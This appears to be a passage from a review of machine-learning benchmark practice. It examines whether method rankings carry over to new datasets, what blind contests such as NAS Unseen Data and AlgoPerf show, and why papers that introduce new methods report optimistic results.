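Kornblith and colleagues did find one clear case of training choices that suited ImageNet and little else. Practitioners sometimes leave an ImageNet-trained network unchanged and train only a simple classifier on its output. When the researchers did this with networks that other groups had published, ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on other datasets. They traced this to four training choices common in one family of networks, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.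 The four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but on the other datasets they lowered accuracy about as much as replacing the best architecture with the worst. After the researchers retrained all 16 networks without these choices, the correlation in this setting rose to 0.99. Fine-tuning the whole network also recovered most of the lost accuracy.

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) drew 500 architectures at random from a large family of convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, instead of using published ones. They chose only designs that needed roughly the same amount of computation, and trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They also made smaller versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 or 2 classes, and compared each dataset with the version closest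 to it in number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Rank correlation with ImageNet | With the ImageNet version closest in classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects in a museum collection | 291 | 63,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 43,000 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 60,000 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 40,000 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
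| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60,000 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | 25,000 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | 8,000 | −0.44 | 0.29 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | 0.51 |

For power lines and natural scenes, picking an architecture by its ImageNet score would have given worse results than picking one at random. The best networks for these two datasets and for CIFAR-100 had few layers, while the best ones for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers. Tuggener and colleagues found that the deeper networks also made more errors on the training images, so they did worse because they had failed to learn the task, not because they had memorised the training set, as deep networks can when it is small.

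Tuggener and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10 conflicts with the other studies. Kornblith and colleagues found a strong correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results, Fang and colleagues repeated the finding, and Salaudeen and Hardt found the same order as on ImageNet, within the margin of error. The choice of networks is a likelier explanation for the conflict than poor training. The 500 networks did have error rates of roughly 18% to 40% on CIFAR-10, against 5% to 6% for well-trained networks of a similar type. But when Tuggener and colleagues trained all 500 for more than six times as long, the best error rate fell below 10% and the correlation with ImageNet became slightly weaker. Published architectures are ones that researchers kept because they worked, and they range from small to very large. A random pool of networks that all need the same amount of computation contains many odd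 shapes that nobody would publish, and it lacks the differences in size that help on many datasets alike.

### Why the studies of images disagree

The table compares the main results. Correlations near 1 mean that ImageNet accuracy predicted performance on the new data well.

| Study | Networks | Training | New data | Agreement with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaudeen and Hardt | 9 published, 57% to 85% on ImageNet | from scratch | 1 web dataset | same order |
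| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 published, 72% to 81% | fine-tuned | 12 web datasets | correlation 0.96 |
| Kornblith and colleagues | the same 16 | from scratch | the same 12 | correlation 0.55 |
| Fang and colleagues | 14 published, 72% to 83% | fine-tuned | 6 practical datasets | correlations 0.05 to 0.44 |
| Tuggener and colleagues | 500 random | from scratch | 8 mixed datasets | rank correlations −0.44 to 0.97 |

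Part of the conflict comes from how much the networks differ in ability. Suppose that moving to a new dataset shifts each network's score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the networks' true abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation between old and new scores is 8/√(8² + 2²) ≈ 0.97. If their abilities have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation is 2/√(2² + 2²) ≈ 0.71, even though the random shifts are the same size. A wide spread raises the correlation in ImageNot, where the weakest and strongest architectures are 28 points apart on ImageNet. The same effect explains why Fang and colleagues saw a clear trend over all 19 networks but hardly any trend among those above 70%.

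Spacing, however, cannot explain the difference between the Fang and Kornblith results. The 16 networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested covered only nine points on ImageNet, a slightly narrower range than that of the 14 networks that Fang and colleagues compared. Averaging does not explain the difference either. Kornblith and colleagues averaged over 12 datasets, which smooths out the peculiarities of each, while the correlations of 0.05 to 0.44 are for single datasets. But averaging the 14 networks' scores over the six practical datasets in the same way gives a correlation of only about 0.3.

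Pretraining does not explain the gap, because it tends to increase agreement with ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues found much closer agreement when they fine-tuned networks than when they trained them from scratch. Tuggener and colleagues repeated their experiment with pretrained networks and found that agreement increased most on the datasets where pretraining raised accuracy most. A network that has learned more from ImageNet can apply more to the new task, whether or not its architecture suits that task. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned every network, which should have increased agreement, so their weak correlations are more striking.

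Dataset size and the number of classes matter mainly for training from scratch. Kornblith and colleagues showed the effect of size. To separate the two, Tuggener and colleagues made a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each. It matched the small datasets only a little better than the full ImageNet did, and much less well than a version with ten classes and the same total number of images, so the number of classes mattered more than the number of images. Neither explains the conflict with fine-tuning, because the practical datasets were about as large as those of Kornblith and colleagues, and CIFAR-10, where the correlation was strong, has only ten classes.

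CIFAR-10 is also the most useful control. Fang and colleagues used the same networks and tuning on it as on their six practical datasets, and the strong correlation returned. The cause must therefore lie in the datasets rather than in the choice of networks, the use of networks trained by other groups or the tuning budget.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images explains the difference. They traced all 12 of the datasets used by Kornblith and colleagues to the web, mostly to search engines and photo-sharing sites, which are also the source of ImageNet. By a standard measure of how different two sets of images are, most of the practical datasets were farther from ImageNet than the web datasets were. The explanation fits the averages better than the individual cases. The protein images were the farthest from ImageNet but had the steepest slope, while photographs of cassava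 leaves look much more like ImageNet's and had a slope near zero. The insect dataset that matched ImageNet so closely in the experiment by Tuggener and colleagues is another exception, since its images show specimens from museum drawers.

ImageNot is therefore a limited test of whether rankings carry over to other datasets. Its classes, labels and pictures differ from ImageNet's, but it has the same number of images, the same number of classes (1,000) and the same origin on the web, and these properties seemed to matter in the other studies. The ImageNet ranking is probably a good guide for another large web dataset with many classes. For a few thousand medical or industrial images, a design from 2014 may do as well as one that beats it by ten points on ImageNet, and better training data or image distortions may improve results more than the choice of design.

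On the practical datasets, VGG caught up with several newer architectures, so some of the gains researchers had made on ImageNet after 2014 were specific to that kind of data. The usual worry is the opposite, that a long-used dataset favours old methods over new ones. The gains could be specific to ImageNet-like data without the networks overfitting the test photographs, which fits the finding that the networks kept their order on a fresh ImageNet test set.

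### Fourteen sensor datasets that no inventor had reported

Another way to look for dataset-specific design is to test whether methods do better on the datasets their inventors chose. Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARENA* for activity recognition, which means inferring from the motion sensors in a phone or watch whether the wearer is walking, cycling or climbing stairs. They took 16 neural architectures published between 2015 and 2026 and trained each from scratch on 29 datasets. They also included three older methods that use simple statistics of the signal. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

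The original papers had relied on a few familiar datasets. Opportunity appeared in 13 of the 16 cases and PAMAP2 in 11, while 14 of the 29 datasets appeared in none of the papers. If the architectures had been tailored to the familiar datasets, their ranking on the 15 reported datasets should differ from their ranking on the other 14.

Burzer and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ. For every pair of methods, one checks whether both rankings put the same method first. Then

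τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in a different order) / (all pairs)

Four methods form six pairs. If two rankings order one pair differently and agree on the other five, τ is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The rankings on the reported and unreported datasets had a τ of 0.80, so they agreed on about 90% of the pairs. For comparison, Burzer and colleagues repeatedly split the 29 datasets at random into groups of 15 and 14, and found a median τ of 0.77. The rankings therefore differed no more between reported and unreported datasets than between the two groups in a typical random split. The same eight architectures led on both the reported and the unreported datasets.

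Burzer and colleagues also compared each architecture with the median architecture on the same dataset. Relative to the median, eight of the 16 did better on the datasets in their own papers and eight did worse. When the researchers cut the sensor readings into two-second pieces instead of three-second ones, six did better and ten did worse. They found no sign of overfitting to the familiar datasets, though they note that the architectures' inventors may have used other datasets during development without reporting them.

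The experiment used the same learning rate, batch size and training schedule for all 16 architectures, without tuning them for any architecture or dataset. This makes the comparison even, but it discards any settings that the inventors had adjusted to Opportunity or PAMAP2. The experiment therefore could not show whether such settings had inflated the published scores.

CNN-HAR, from 2015, was the oldest of the 16 neural architectures and came first overall, with an average score of 74.4 out of 100 and an average rank of 4.9. On every dataset, it scored within 10.3 points of the best method. Eleven years of published improvements had apparently not led to better activity recognition under equal conditions.

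This result is weaker evidence against the newer designs than it may seem. Eight architectures were within 2.5 points of each other, and the runner-up beat CNN-HAR on 15 of the 29 datasets. Burzer and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and newer designs might gain more from individual tuning. Several newer designs also aimed to be smaller and faster, and they made progress there rather than in accuracy. TinierHAR, from 2025, scored 73.0 with about a tenth of CNN-HAR's parameters and classified a signal on a phone in 3.8 milliseconds, compared with 13.6 for CNN-HAR.

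### How many datasets a stable ranking needs

If rankings vary so much between datasets, a comparison on one or two of them is weak evidence, whether the datasets are old or new. To measure how weak, Burzer and colleagues randomly drew two groups of datasets with none in common, ranked the methods on each group and calculated τ between the two rankings. They left out the two weakest methods, which rank last on almost every dataset and would have made the two rankings seem to agree more. The last column is calculated from τ.

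| Datasets in each group | Median τ | Pairs of methods in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 19% |
| 14 | 0.68 | 16% |

They suggest about ten datasets as a reasonable minimum. The original papers for ten of the 16 architectures used fewer than four of the 29 datasets. Even with 14 datasets in each group, about one pair in six changed order, mostly because the leading methods are so close that small differences decide their ranking.

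These figures are a useful baseline for any comparison between an old dataset and a new one. If a researcher had tested the 17 methods on Opportunity and then on one unfamiliar dataset, a large change in the ranking would have been normal, and not evidence that anyone had overfitted to Opportunity. The number of datasets needed will differ in other fields, and should be smaller where methods are farther apart in performance or datasets are more alike, as the perfect agreement between ImageNet and ImageNot illustrates.

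Some of the variation comes from the number of sensor channels in a dataset, which is high when people wear several devices, for example. The random forest had an average rank of 13.1 on datasets with fewer than nine channels and 6.1 on the rest, while CNN-HAR did about equally well on both. The number of activities to tell apart made little difference to the ranking, whereas the number of classes did affect it in the experiment with 500 image networks.

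### Hospital records

Pollet and McDermott (2026) found more stable rankings in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, which compared 12 algorithms for predicting events from patients' electronic records in two hospital databases. For each database, they defined ten tasks that matter to doctors, such as predicting organ failure or death, and generated ten more by picking a random event and time span for each. AI coding agents rebuilt all 12 algorithms by the same procedure, with human review, so that no algorithm received special care.

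The average rankings on any two of the four sets of tasks agreed on 76% to 92% of the pairs of algorithms, equivalent to a τ of about 0.5 to 0.8. One algorithm came first in all four sets and the same three came last, but the order of those in the middle varied. Rankings on individual tasks were more alike across the two databases when the task had the same medical meaning in both. Pollet and McDermott call the findings across databases preliminary because there were only two.

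As in activity recognition, the winner used an old technique, gradient-boosted trees, which researchers had applied to hospital records since at least 2017. The technique adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A 2017 version that used a short list of measurements clinicians had selected did much worse. The winning version, first released in 2024, summarised every recorded code over many time spans, which gave the trees nearly six million features on the larger database. An experimenter who had included only the 2017 version would have concluded that neural networks had overtaken the trees.

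## Contests on datasets the entrants have not seen

When researchers retrain other people's methods on a new dataset, a method may do badly only because they chose poor settings for it. When inventors run the comparison, they may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. A contest on withheld datasets can avoid both problems, because the inventors prepare their own methods and submit the code, and the organisers run every entry on data that none of the inventors has seen.

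### How a blind contest works

These contests are most common in automated machine learning, where the method is a program that chooses and tunes a model for whatever dataset it receives. ChaLearn, which runs machine learning contests, held one from 2014 to 2016. A simpler one began in November 2017, according to CodaLab, a website that hosts contests. Entrants practised on five datasets and could submit code as often as they liked. In March 2018, the organisers ran each entrant's last submission on new datasets, and entrants could not submit again.

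A public dataset that is new to the field offers less protection than a blind contest. Inventors can try many versions of their method on it, adjust the settings by hand after each one and publish the best score. They can also test on several new datasets and report only the ones where they won. In a blind contest they can do neither, because the organisers choose the data and run the code. The code may still tune its settings automatically, but only with the training data and computing time that every entrant gets. If the dataset has never been online, contamination is not a concern either. Kaggle's contests are less strict, because entrants work on the training data for months and only the test answers are secret.

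A blind contest removes the advantages inventors get from accumulated tuning and from running their own comparisons. They can put extra care only into making their methods work on unfamiliar data, which is what the contest is supposed to measure.

Entrants can still fit their programs to the practice datasets, which helps if the withheld ones are similar. The organisers of the 2017 contest had announced that the withheld datasets would be similar. *AutoML Decathlon* describes a harder test, a 2022 contest of the same name. Entrants practised on 10 public tasks, and the organisers scored the final programs on 10 private ones. Both sets varied widely in subject, size and type of answer. Burzer and colleagues also recommend about 10 datasets for a reasonably stable ranking in activity recognition.

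A blind contest also prevents experts from adjusting a method to a new problem, as they normally would. ChaLearn's contest had separate phases in which people could tune their models by hand, and the automatic programs still performed worse than the hand-tuned models. A method that loses a blind contest may therefore be the better choice for someone with the time and skill to tune it.

### Eight disguised datasets

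Neural architecture search programs design neural networks automatically. They search a large set of possible networks, called a search space, that developers have defined in advance, for the one that suits a given dataset. Geada, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets*, point out that researchers have developed these programs mostly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some popular benchmarks store scores for every network in a search space, so a program can look up a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy without training it. Because researchers already know which networks do well on CIFAR-10, they may have built search methods that find those networks and little else.

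Geada's team organised a series of contests on unseen data. According to CodaLab, the 2021 round began with a practice phase in March, and the final phase, on new datasets, began in May. The organisers warned entrants not to tailor their programs too strongly to the practice data. CodaLab's *Some recommendations from the organizers* explains that the organisers would retrain every submitted network from scratch with the same fixed settings, so entrants had little to gain from tuning the training procedure.

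The series produced eight datasets.

| Dataset | Each example | What to predict | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | three MNIST digits, one in each colour channel | their sum | 20 |
| MultNIST | three MNIST digits, one in each colour channel | the last digit of their product | 10 |
| CIFARTile | four CIFAR-10 photographs in a grid | how many different classes they show | 4 |
| Language | four six-letter words | the language | 10 |
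| Gutenberg | three consecutive words from a book | the author | 6 |
| Isabella | five seconds of recorded music | the era of composition | 4 |
| GeoClassing | a satellite image | the country | 10 |
| Chesseract | a position late in a grandmaster's game | the result | 3 |

Each AddNIST image contains three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, and the label encodes their sum. If the red channel contains a 2, the green a 9 and the blue a 4, the sum is 15 and the label is 14, because the labels start from zero. Anyone who knows this can separate the channels, read each digit with an ordinary MNIST model and add up the results. A search program has to find a network that can learn to read the digits and add them from labelled examples alone.

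The Language dataset encodes text as images. Its makers took six-letter words from spelling dictionaries for ten languages and removed any with accents or the letters y or z, which left an alphabet of 24 letters. Four words from one language form a string of 24 letters, such as "uvulas minted suckle debits" without the spaces. Each string becomes a grid of 24 by 24 pixels, with position in the string along one axis and the alphabet along the other, so each letter is a single dark pixel. No word appears in both the training and the test data, so a network has to learn which letters and combinations are typical of a language.

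The makers also disguised the datasets by giving them the dimensions of familiar benchmarks. Some of the images are 64 pixels square with three colour channels, and several datasets have 50,000 training examples, like CIFAR-10. When the organisers asked entrants to guess what the practice datasets were, most recognised the ones that a person could solve, such as digit sums, but nobody identified those that people can hardly solve without special tools, such as the Language dataset. Entrants who recognised a practice dataset would still not have known what was in the withheld ones.

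### Random search against published methods

Geada and colleagues compared the best contest entries with three published search methods and seven well-known networks, six of them designed by hand. The seventh, MnasNet, came from an automated search and was not the best of the seven on any dataset. Two of the search methods, PC-DARTS and DrNAS, used the standard DARTS search space. As a control, the team picked networks from that space by random search. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

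| Dataset | Best hand-designed network | PC-DARTS | DrNAS | Random search in the same space | Bonsai-Net | Best contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | 94.87 | 96.60 | 97.06 | 97.07 | 97.91 | 95.06 |
| MultNIST | 94.01 | 96.68 | 98.10 | 96.55 | 97.17 | 95.45 |
| CIFARTile | 51.28 | 92.28 | 81.08 | 90.74 | 91.47 | 73.08 |
| Language | 93.97 | 90.12 | 88.55 | 90.12 | 87.65 | 89.71 |
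| Gutenberg | 45.53 | 49.12 | 46.62 | 47.72 | 48.57 | 50.85 |
| Isabella | 63.27 | 65.77 | 64.53 | 66.35 | 64.08 | 61.42 |
| GeoClassing | 94.21 | 94.61 | 96.03 | 95.54 | 95.66 | 96.08 |
| Chesseract | 59.60 | 57.20 | 58.24 | 59.16 | 60.76 | 62.98 |

Random search matched or beat both PC-DARTS and DrNAS on four of the eight datasets: AddNIST, Language, Isabella and Chesseract. Its lead on AddNIST was one test image. Averaged over all eight datasets, random search reached 80.4%, PC-DARTS 80.3% and DrNAS 78.8%, so the two more sophisticated methods did no better overall than random search.

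Nearly all the networks in the DARTS space are probably decent, so it matters little which one a program picks. This seems a likelier explanation of the two methods' results than overfitting to CIFAR-10, because the methods may not have had a clear lead over random search even on older datasets. Geada and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and colleagues, who found that methods using such search spaces often did not significantly outperform random search.

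The results for Bonsai-Net, which has its own search space, fit this explanation. Networks picked at random from that space scored 34% on AddNIST, compared with 98% for Bonsai-Net, and did no better than guessing on CIFARTile. A good search method is valuable in this space because it contains many bad networks. On Chesseract, however, random search in the same space scored 68.83%, eight points more than Bonsai-Net.

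In the summary comparison by Geada and colleagues, contest entries have the highest accuracy on the Gutenberg, GeoClassing and Chesseract datasets. Geada and colleagues suggest that methods designed for unseen data may generalise better, but the evidence for this is weak. The summary leaves out random search, which did better than the best contest entry on Chesseract. On GeoClassing, the contest entry leads by 0.05 percentage points, or about four of the 8,751 test images. That leaves only Gutenberg as support, where the contest entry leads by 1.7 points on 6,000 test examples, roughly twice the standard error if the two networks err independently.

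### How fair the comparison was

The hand-designed networks all used the same untuned training recipe, with one learning rate and 64 passes through the training data. ConvNeXt, from 2022, scored 38% on AddNIST, while AlexNet, from 2012, scored 95%. AlexNet beat ConvNeXt on all eight datasets. On ImageNot, with equal tuning budgets, ConvNeXt had come second of nine and AlexNet last. The new datasets may suit simple networks better, but poorly chosen settings probably explain much of the reversal, and Geada and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have helped ConvNeXt.

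Two published sets of scores for ResNet-18 show how much such details can matter. Geada and colleagues report 87.0% on Language and 80.3% on GeoClassing. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists 92.2% and 90.1%, taken from an earlier paper. The difference of about ten points on GeoClassing is five times the gap between the best hand-designed network and the best contest entry, so readers cannot tell from the original table whether automatic design beats hand design on these datasets.

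The contest entries had a different handicap, because their developers had 24 hours of computing for three datasets, while the published search methods ran in their usual configuration. This affected what entrants could try. In the 2021 round, ChoiSangbum (2021), in *except ingestion, training question*, asked to halve the number of training passes to fit a search into 12 hours, and the organisers refused because they had scored all earlier entries with the full 64. dingzixiang (2021), in *Only one machine for algorithm evaluation*, complained of waiting two or three days for a single submission, because a software fault had left the organisers with one machine. A contest that pays for everyone's computing can afford only a few datasets, and rankings based on so few are unreliable, as the experiments on activity recognition showed.

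Three of the eight datasets are also less new than they seem, because AddNIST and MultNIST are made from MNIST digits and CIFARTile from CIFAR-10 photographs. The best published search method beat the best contest entry on all three, by 19 points on CIFARTile, while the contest entries won on three of the other five. One would expect this pattern if the published methods were partly designed for CIFAR-10 and similar images. The contest's time limit could also have caused it, but the contest entries did about as well as the published methods on GeoClassing, whose images are almost as large as those of CIFARTile. With so few datasets, the pattern is suggestive at most.

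Chesseract exposed a more obvious dependence on familiar data when it crashed some entrants' programs. It represents a chessboard with 12 channels, one for each type and colour of piece, but the developers had written their code for the one or three channels of ordinary images. Users whose medical scans or sensor readings had a different number of channels would have met the same fault. Testing on new CIFAR-10 photographs could not have revealed it, because they all have three channels.

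Geada and colleagues do not report how the same search methods, trained the same way, rank on CIFAR-10, although that comparison would best answer the original question. Without it, the new scores show which methods did well on the new data, but not whether CIFAR-10 had ranked the methods misleadingly.

### Later tests on the same data, and a new contest

Jeong and colleagues used seven of the datasets to test AgentNAS, in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 designs a network and a search space around it, and a conventional search program then explores that space. To imitate the contest, they called each task "TASK_X" and told the model only the dimensions of the data and how they would score the answers. The model could examine the data by running code, but Chesseract was the only dataset for which it worked out what the data represented. The datasets had been public since 2023, so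 this was a weaker test than one on withheld data.

AgentNAS had an average error of 13.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best of six conventional methods on each dataset. Its accuracy was 99.5% on Language, where no method in the original comparison had reached 94%, and 99.0% on GeoClassing. The contest scores were therefore well below what was possible, even on tasks that look hopeless to a person. AgentNAS could test up to 320 designs per dataset and choose its own training settings, so its lead does not come from better architectures alone. Conventional methods did better on all three datasets made from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and slightly better on Chesseract.

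The newest contest in the series also gives entrants control over training. Ericsson (2026), in *NAS Unseen Data Challenge @ AutoML 2026*, invited teams to submit a complete pipeline, consisting of a search space, a search algorithm and a training policy. Entrants developed their pipelines with a starter kit, and in July the organisers ran the code to check that it worked. They planned to rank the entries by running them on secret datasets, and to announce the winners at the AutoML 2026 conference in Ljubljana. This design removes the fixed training recipe that could have put unusual networks at a disadvantage in 2021, but readers will no longer be able to tell from a winning score whether the architecture or the training made the difference.

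### AlgoPerf: known datasets with altered networks

AlgoPerf is a contest for training algorithms, the rules for changing a network's weights during training. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues designed it to reward algorithms that work on many problems (*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, 2023). Entrants submit an algorithm but do not choose the network or the data. The organisers measure how long the algorithm takes to train each of several networks to a target score on identical machines.

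*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, which had eight workloads that entrants knew in advance, such as recognising ImageNet photographs, transcribing speech and translating text. A workload is a combination of a dataset, a network, a target and a time limit. Entrants could submit under either of two sets of rules. With external tuning, the organisers tried five settings from a range the entrant had specified and counted the fastest. With self-tuning, the algorithm ran without any outside adjustment but had three times as long.

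Because entrants could tune their algorithms to the eight known workloads, the organisers added six held-out workloads. They had prepared a list of variants for each dataset, and after the entries were final they drew one variant per dataset at random. Each variant used the same data with a modified network. The variant drawn for medical imaging, for example, had a different activation function (the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input), and the one drawn for speech recognition had a different method of rescaling signals between layers.

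Everyone knew the data, so these variants are not withheld datasets in the sense used so far. Dahl and colleagues intended the variants to simulate new problems, but the variants can only show whether an algorithm depends on details of the network. An algorithm that worked unusually well on ImageNet photographs would keep that advantage on the ImageNet variant. The contest also measured success on validation data and had no separate test set.

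Entries earned no points on the held-out workloads, but an entry that failed on a variant lost its score on the corresponding known workload. This happened nine times, seven of them under external tuning, where it affected about 8% of the scores. The published running times show that in eight of the nine cases the algorithm reached the variant's target within the time limit. It failed only because another rule disqualified any run that took more than four times as long as the fastest. Five of these eight cases were on the same workload, predicting properties of molecules, on which an entry called CASPR Adaptive was exceptionally quick. In the ninth case, CASPR Adaptive stopped with an error on the translation variant.

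When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the results without the held-out workloads, only two entries, CASPR Adaptive and Amos, swapped places. Distributed Shampoo, the winner under external tuning, trained networks about 28% faster than a well-tuned standard algorithm on the known workloads and reached the target on all six held-out variants. So there is little sign that the entries were fitted to the particular networks in the contest. However, the entrants knew the variants were coming and may have avoided tricks that would have failed on them. Kasimbeg and colleagues note that the recalculation cannot measure this deterrent effect.

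The contest took 4,270 training runs and about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each. The held-out workloads accounted for six of every 14 runs. People also had to design the variants, and couldn't sample them until the entries were final. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend replacing the six held-out workloads with one or two additional known ones.

Adding known workloads makes a ranking more stable. When Kasimbeg and colleagues removed one known workload at a time, the winners changed in only one case, whereas a subset of three workloads gave a substantially different order. A wider range of public workloads also makes it harder to tune for all of them at once, but entrants with a year to prepare could still adjust their algorithms to each one.

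### One setting for every problem

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with 13 self-tuning entries and nine fixed workloads, including a new one on language modelling. Each entry had to use the same settings on all nine workloads, except for the number of examples processed at a time. Schedule-Free AdamW had won the self-tuning part of the first contest, and a revised version won this round, although it reached the target on only six workloads.

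A contest tests the submitted code rather than the idea behind it. The runner-up, for example, was based on AdEMAMix, which extends the standard algorithm AdamW by adding a long-term memory of earlier steps. The entry's developers had set the memory to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the memory was barely used and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the memory came twelfth. It trained the language model quickly but did poorly on other workloads.

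Kasimbeg and colleagues then measured how much worse an algorithm performs when nobody can tune it to each problem. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four algorithms on all nine workloads. A run's score is the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, so higher is better. For runs that came close to the target, the time needed is partly estimated.

| Algorithm | Average with the best settings for each workload | Average with the best single combination for all nine | Share kept |
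|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is clearly the best of the four when settings are chosen for each workload, but NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, is slightly better when one combination of settings is used for all workloads. The first column is somewhat optimistic, because it uses the best of 100 tries after the fact, and Muon had five settings to adjust while NAdamW had three. Even so, which of two algorithms does better on the same data can depend on whether tuning is allowed. A newer method that loses to an older one on an unfamiliar dataset under untuned settings may therefore need more tuning, even if nobody ever fitted the older method to an old benchmark.

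## How papers that introduce a method compare it with its rivals

Few methods are tested in a blind contest, so readers usually judge a method by the paper that introduces it, in which its inventors chose the datasets, the rival methods and the scoring rule. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals that tested methods on simulated or real data. Of these articles, 106 introduced at least one of the methods they tested.

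Salzberg's *On Comparing Classifiers* (1997) criticised repeatedly comparing methods on the same public datasets. Lange and colleagues cite it when warning that inventors who know a dataset well may let that knowledge shape a method before they run it on the data. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), Hand argued that simple old classifiers already achieve most of the possible accuracy, and that the small gains of newer ones may disappear in practical use.

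### How often new methods win

The usual remedy is a neutral comparison study. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2018) gives three conditions for such a study. The article's main purpose must be to compare methods, not to introduce a new one. The authors must be reasonably impartial, and someone who published one of the methods six months earlier probably isn't. They must also choose the methods, datasets and scores on rational grounds.

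*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined 55 articles on classification, published in seven leading journals from 2010 to 2012, that compared at least two methods on real data. Twelve compared only existing methods, and five of these named no clear winner. The other 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that it did worse than its rivals. About a third reported that the new method was better, about a third that it was similarly accurate but had some other advantage, and about a third only that it was similar. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that sorting the articles into these groups was subjective.

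The lack of defeats for new methods doesn't prove bias, because researchers drop ideas that fail and newer methods ought to be better on average. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem by following the same pairs of methods across papers. The methods clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In 18 of 19 pairs, the paper that introduced the newer method ranked it above the older one. In later papers by researchers who had developed neither method, the newer one won only 64.3% of 77 comparisons, with ties counting as half.

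Two equally good methods would each win about half the time. The newer methods' win rate fell from about 45 percentage points above one half to 14, so by this rough measure they kept about a third of their advantage. General progress cannot explain the fall, because the two methods in each pair stayed the same. Buchka and colleagues call the study illustrative. They recorded only which method won, not by how much, and the person who read the papers knew which ones the inventors had written.

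None of this requires dishonesty. Boulesteix and Eugster note that researchers tend to accept a poor result from a rival's program but would look for a bug if their own program did badly. They also imagine ten teams that have the same idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a lucky result, and one adjusts the method until it wins on the available data. Readers see only the last two teams' papers.

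### Exchanging the tests of two papers

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for the causes of this optimism with an experiment they call cross-design validation. They took two methods for the same task and used the published code to rerun the comparison from the paper that introduced each one. Then they tested each method in the other paper's comparison, using that paper's datasets, rival methods and scores.

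The comparisons covered two tasks in biology. PINSPlus and NEMO use molecular data to sort cancer patients into subtypes, and one test of success is whether survival differs between the subtypes by more than chance would explain. SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples, and their inventors had tested them mainly on simulated data.

| Method | In its own paper's comparison | In the other paper's comparison |
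|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | clearly first, with survival differences on 25 of 34 datasets | among the three worst at finding survival differences |
| NEMO | first or tied for first on two of four measures | still first |
| SFMEB | first in 13 of 15 simulations | behind every rival in 17 of 24 simulations |
| MBCdeg | good in most simulations, failed in some | behind every rival in 10 of 15 simulations |

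Three of the four methods did worse in the other paper's comparison. When Nießl and colleagues swapped the datasets, the rivals and the scores one at a time, the datasets made the most difference. This was surprising for the cancer methods, because both papers had used the same public archive and all ten of NEMO's cancer types were among PINSPlus's 34. In its own paper, PINSPlus had found survival differences for nine of those ten. But the two teams had prepared the data differently. For one type of lung cancer, PINSPlus's version had 110 patients and 23,348 measurements of DNA methylation per patient, while NEMO's had 341 patients and 5,000 measurements. Preparing a familiar dataset differently can apparently change a ranking as much as switching to a new one.

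Nießl and colleagues discuss four possible causes:

- **The inventors fit the test to the method.** They may plan a comparison that suits their method, or drop unfavourable results afterwards.
- **The inventors fit the method to the test.** They improve it by trial and error, often on the same data that they later use to evaluate it.
- **Later users have less skill with it.** Nießl's team copied each method's settings from its original paper and fixed them before seeing any results. PINSPlus's inventors might have rescaled NEMO's data first.
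- **The new test has a different purpose.** SFMEB's selling point is that it skips normalisation, a step that can go wrong when the samples differ greatly. MBCdeg's simulations contained few of the difficulties that make this an advantage.

Nießl's team cannot determine from the experiment how much each cause contributed, and does not assume that any of the inventors rigged their comparison. One mistake even worked against SFMEB's inventors, because a default setting in the software used for their paper made some of the rivals' scores too high. SFMEB's lead grew once the team corrected those scores.

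NEMO was the method that held up, and its inventors had the least freedom to choose a favourable test. They added it to a benchmark study they had already published, so the datasets and rival methods were fixed, although they could still have adjusted NEMO to suit them.
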